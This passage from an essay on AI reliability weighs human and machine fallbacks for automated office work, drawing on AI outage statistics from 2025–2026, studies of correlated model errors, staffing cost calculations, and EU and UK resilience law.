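The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments. He was defending algebraic notation, but the argument applies at least as well to machines. A society that kept people in practice at everything it had automated would have few people free to do anything new.

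Telephone exchanges, for example, once relied on operators, who connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Automatic switches replaced them over several decades, and traffic grew until no affordable number of operators could have handled it. Rather than fall back on operators, the American company AT&T made the switches dependable. Its No. 1 ESS, an electronic exchange that entered service in New Jersey in 1965, had duplicate processors, and its designers aimed for no more than two hours out of service in forty years.

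A human reserve can also be the more dangerous choice. NATS rejected typing in flight plans by hand on a large scale, partly because it expected errors. Even Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, to failures that happen too fast for a person to help.

Dependable machines still fail. On 15 January 1990 a minor fault made one of AT&T's long-distance switches reset itself. When it came back, its messages triggered a programming error in neighbouring switches, which also reset and spread the problem to others. All 114 switches ran the same software, and about half the calls on the network failed for some nine hours. This example is compatible with the view that no manual fallback is needed, because AT&T responded by correcting the program, which served telephone users better than bringing back the switchboards would have.

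The argument is harder to extend to professional work. A caller knows at once that a call has failed or reached the wrong person, while the parties to an AI-written contract may not find a mistake in it for years. Eliminating outages would not prevent such mistakes. AT&T also employed engineers who knew how a switch connected a call, whereas an AI supplier may employ nobody who knows how to assess an insurance claim.

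In 2016 the Canadian government introduced a pay system called Phoenix, after cutting about 1,200 pay advisers' posts and moving their work to a centre with about 550 staff. By June 2017, according to the country's Auditor General, uncorrected pay errors exceeded C$520 million. The government could not have paid the whole civil service by hand even with the advisers, but it had too few people who understood the pay rules to correct the system's mistakes.

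### How often AI services fail

The best-known figures on AI outages come from Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects users' reports of problems. Ookla counts a day as severe when a service draws more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. By that measure, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six days of severe disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

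nocode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* notes that this does not measure uptime. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, which lowers its median for the whole period. By March 2026 it averaged 2,830 reports a day, three times as many as in February. A fault that few people would have reported in early 2025 could therefore count as severe a year later because Claude had more users. ChatGPT had many users throughout, so its median is high and it rarely passes the threshold, although it produced some of the largest spikes.

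The suppliers' own status pages give a better idea of the time lost. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that the service that lets other programs use its models was available 99.05 per cent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) equates this to about 20 hours of disruption and calls it substandard for business software. By early September availability had risen to 99.5 per cent, which means about 11 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.4 per cent for Claude's website and 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT over the same 90 days. Those figures mean about 13 and eight hours of downtime respectively, whereas AT&T's target for its exchange would have allowed about 45 seconds.

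For most offices this is still only a nuisance. If the 13 hours were spread evenly across day and night, a firm open 40 hours a week would experience about three of them. If they all fell in working hours, the firm would lose about 2.5 per cent of its working time.

Individual incidents also tend to be short. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of errors, and its *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records 4 hours 24 minutes. Most office work can wait that long. During the September outages, the University of Iowa, which had seen no direct effect on campus, advised staff and students to try again in a few moments and to use other tools for critical tasks. But uptime figures are little help in judging how a firm would manage if it lost access for several weeks, as in Italy's ChatGPT ban, and they don't count silent errors.

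### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September, Claude began returning errors at about 13:25 UTC and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, at 13:30. ChatGPT followed at 14:43. All three companies had restored service by 17:07. Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes. This may overstate how long people had no working alternative, because OpenAI applied its first fix after 34 minutes and the failures did not affect every user. People complained about Gemini too, but Google had recorded no incident when CircleID published *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

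Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, one of its partners, has agreed to use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the data centre is in Memphis and SpaceXAI owns the chips.

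Claude and Grok may therefore have failed together because they shared a building, and the outages began at nearly the same time, which fits this explanation. But Anthropic cited only an "infrastructure issue" and named no site. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which sounds unrelated. Some coverage pointed to a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no such failure in Microsoft's own records. Mark Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, suggests that people and programs leaving one failed service may also put extra load on the next.

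Over the 90 days, ChatGPT was down 0.36 per cent of the time and Claude's website 0.6 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once for an average of about 2.8 minutes (0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600 minutes). They were both down for 93 minutes in one morning. This doesn't prove a shared cause, since independent failures would also produce an occasional long overlap and many quarters with none. But a firm is taking a risk if it relies on this calculation and plans for only three minutes without either service.

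A second supplier would still have been well worth having. If the September overlap was the only time both services were down in those 90 days, a Claude user who could switch to ChatGPT would have had no service for about an hour and a half instead of 13 hours.

### Which failures a second machine covers

Most serious AI outages seem to begin in the equipment and software around the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the primary cause of those affecting language model services. Another supplier can cover such a failure if it has separate infrastructure, but customers can rarely tell whether it does. According to Tauschek, a faulty update at Google Cloud in June 2025 also disabled several Cloudflare services, because Cloudflare relied on outside storage that failed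 at the same time, so a firm using one company as a backup for the other would have lost services from both.

The firm also has to be able to switch to the backup. Ticong suggests temporarily taking the main model out of a workflow to see whether employees can finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. Tauschek adds that the firm should keep its account and reserved capacity with the second supplier active. Otherwise it may be asking for them at the same time as other firms. Switching is harder when an AI agent stops halfway through a long job, because it may already have sent payments or changed records. The person or model that takes over must first find out what the agent did.

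A model on the firm's own computers would keep working if the supplier had an outage or went bankrupt, or if the internet connection failed. Notebookcheck notes that some models now fit on ordinary devices, though they are not as good as the large ones online. The firm would also be responsible for repairs. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traced the main reliability problems to the complicated software and settings needed to run the models, rather than to flaws in the models. A small firm's backup might break down more often than the service it replaces.

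Older software that follows fixed rules is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. But it covers only the tasks its makers foresaw, and somebody has to keep its rules up to date. The Finnish accountants could still open their old program after the firm replaced it, and its past results helped them a great deal. But it could not have applied tax rules that changed later.

| Failure | Another AI supplier | A model on the firm's own computers | Older rule-based software | People |
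|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier is down for a few hours | Works, unless the two share infrastructure | Works, with lower quality | Works for the tasks it covers | Can do urgent cases |
| The supplier closes | Works once the firm has adapted its prompts | Works, with lower quality | Works for the tasks it covers | Can do everything only after hiring |
| The firm's internet connection fails | Fails too | Works | Works if installed locally | Can work if records are within reach |
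| Ransomware locks the firm's computers | Works only from clean machines with copies of the records | Probably fails too | Probably fails too | Can work from paper or separate copies |
| A regulator bans this use of AI | Fails too | Fails too | Usually still allowed | Can work |
| A silent error | Helps if the two models disagree | Helps if the two models disagree | Helps if a fixed rule gives the answer | Help if they know the work |

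### Models that make the same mistakes

A firm could give two models the same cases and have a person review only those on which they disagree, but several studies suggest that this would miss many errors because models' mistakes are often related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. As models improve, they should make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

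*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but a person would have to know the law to tell which one.

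In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who judged it unlikely has a large error. But if people's errors are this much less correlated, a second human opinion would be more useful than a second model's.

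Asking how confident the models are may not help either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, though this was an exploratory comparison on only 46 difficult science questions. Several of the models in these studies are also well behind current ones, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 system. The likely causes of shared errors, such as similar training data, remain.

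In Litvak's experiment with errors planted in psychology papers, by contrast, the AI systems together caught many more errors than the best one alone. The difference probably comes from how the firm uses the answers. If it takes a vote, it loses a correct objection that comes from only one model. It can keep such objections by collecting all of them, but then somebody who knows the subject has to sort the good ones from the false alarms. A second model therefore helps an expert get more done in the same time, but the firm still needs the expert.

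### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested preserving skill by letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators evidently wanted to work by hand. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

An office can follow her suggestion by giving people some cases to do without AI. Take the earlier firm that handles 500 cases a week with 12.5 people because automation makes each of them four times as productive. If it does 5 per cent of its cases by hand, those 25 cases need 2.5 people and the other 475 need 11.9, so it must employ 14.4 people, or 15 per cent more. In general, doing a share *s* of the cases by hand raises the number of staff by a proportion

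s(k − 1).

With a *k* of 20, the same 5 per cent nearly doubles the staff, from 2.5 people to 4.9. Bainbridge anticipated this too, writing that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Besides giving people practice, the 25 hand-done cases may reveal silent errors if the firm also runs the software on them and compares the results. If the software applies a rule wrongly in one case in ten, a week's hand-done cases have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one affected case. An error in one case in 200 would turn up only about once every eight weeks. The comparison works only if people finish their own version before they see the software's, and if they get it right.

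Other ways of keeping a human reserve supply different things:

| Measure | What it supplies | Approximate cost to the example firm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing 5% of cases by hand | Skill, and a chance of noticing silent errors | 1.9 more posts, or about $190,000 a year | Enough people for a full fallback |
| Switching off the AI for one day a quarter | Proof that staff can reach the records, and a measure of how much they can do in time | About $15,000 a year | Enough practice for difficult work |
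| A minimum number of staff | Enough people to finish urgent work in time | Nothing while *k* is 4; $500,000 a year for five more posts if *k* reaches 20 | Skill, if the staff only approve AI output |
| Retained specialists | Knowledge of the work, and someone to teach it | One or two salaries, partly offset by their other work | Enough people |
| Ranking tasks by urgency | Less work for the same people to finish in time | A few days of planning, with regular updates | Skill, and access to records |

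The rehearsal cost in this table assumes that staff complete 25 cases a day without AI instead of their usual 100. Four such days leave a backlog of 300 cases, each requiring $50 of labour. This is a small expense for what the firm would learn, including which steps nobody remembers. The Finnish accountants might have discovered the missing allocation of depreciation differences in an afternoon if somebody had compared their work with the program's.

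Bainbridge pointed out that rehearsals can't simulate unknown faults, so training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Engineers also need to rehearse restoring machines. According to Tauschek, Amazon's storage service took more than four hours to recover from a failure in 2017 because nobody had fully restarted its largest parts for years.

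Specialists lose their skill without practice, like anyone else. Bainbridge warned that a supervisor called in to help an operator will be unable to take over without reviewing the relevant knowledge and practising. A firm that keeps two senior accountants for emergencies should therefore have them prepare real accounts regularly. It needs at least two because one may resign, as the Finnish firm's key user did.

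Sometimes the specialists can work for another organization. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s because satellites did the job better. It brought the subject back in 2015, after the navy began to worry that an enemy might jam or hack the satellites, with help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it. A profession could similarly keep a rarely used skill alive in a few universities or firms, though they could not supply many people at short notice.

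Ranking tasks is probably the first step, because it takes little effort and determines how large a reserve the firm needs. Tauschek recommends deciding in advance which work can wait, which can go to a smaller model and which must be done manually. Staff need to be able to find the ranking without the failed system.

Little is known about how well these fallbacks work for AI. Tauschek advises companies to disable a supplier on purpose and measure how long the switch takes, how good the output is, how quickly the queue recovers and what the switch costs, but gives no results from a company that has done so. If companies have run such tests, they don't seem to have published the results. The closest published equivalent may be the Korean experiment, in which ten people gave up language models for four days, but it didn't measure the quality of their work or how much they could do without the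 models.

### What the law requires

Financial firms have the most detailed legal duties to keep working through a failure. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Most of them must have continuity and recovery plans for their computer systems, test the plans at least once a year, and maintain backups and enough spare computing capacity. If an outside supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs a plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house. A firm could include people in these plans, but the act does not require it to keep staff who can do the work by hand.

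British rules focus on how long customers can go without a service. Banks, insurers and certain other firms must identify their important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the most disruption they could allow without causing intolerable harm. Since 31 March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible circumstances. Each firm sets its own limits and must justify them, as regulators do not fix a standard number of hours.

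A British firm must also document the people, technology and information that each important service needs. This could reveal that no employee can assess a claim without AI. The firm may still meet its time limit by using a second supplier, or by waiting for its system to return if the system can then clear the backlog in time. The limit also does little to protect against silent errors, because it covers interruptions, and a service can send out wrong decisions without being interrupted.

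The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring human skill, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether someone should get a loan. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the act's list of sensitive uses (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and to August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The duties for the listed uses, including human oversight, have not changed (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

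When they do apply, Article 15 will require these systems to be robust, which may be achieved through technical redundancy, including backup plans. Article 26 will require organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, those people must be able to disregard the system's output, decide not to use it or stop it. A bank could comply with the oversight requirements by giving a trained employee the authority to switch off its loan system, even if nobody at the bank could then assess the waiting applications by hand.
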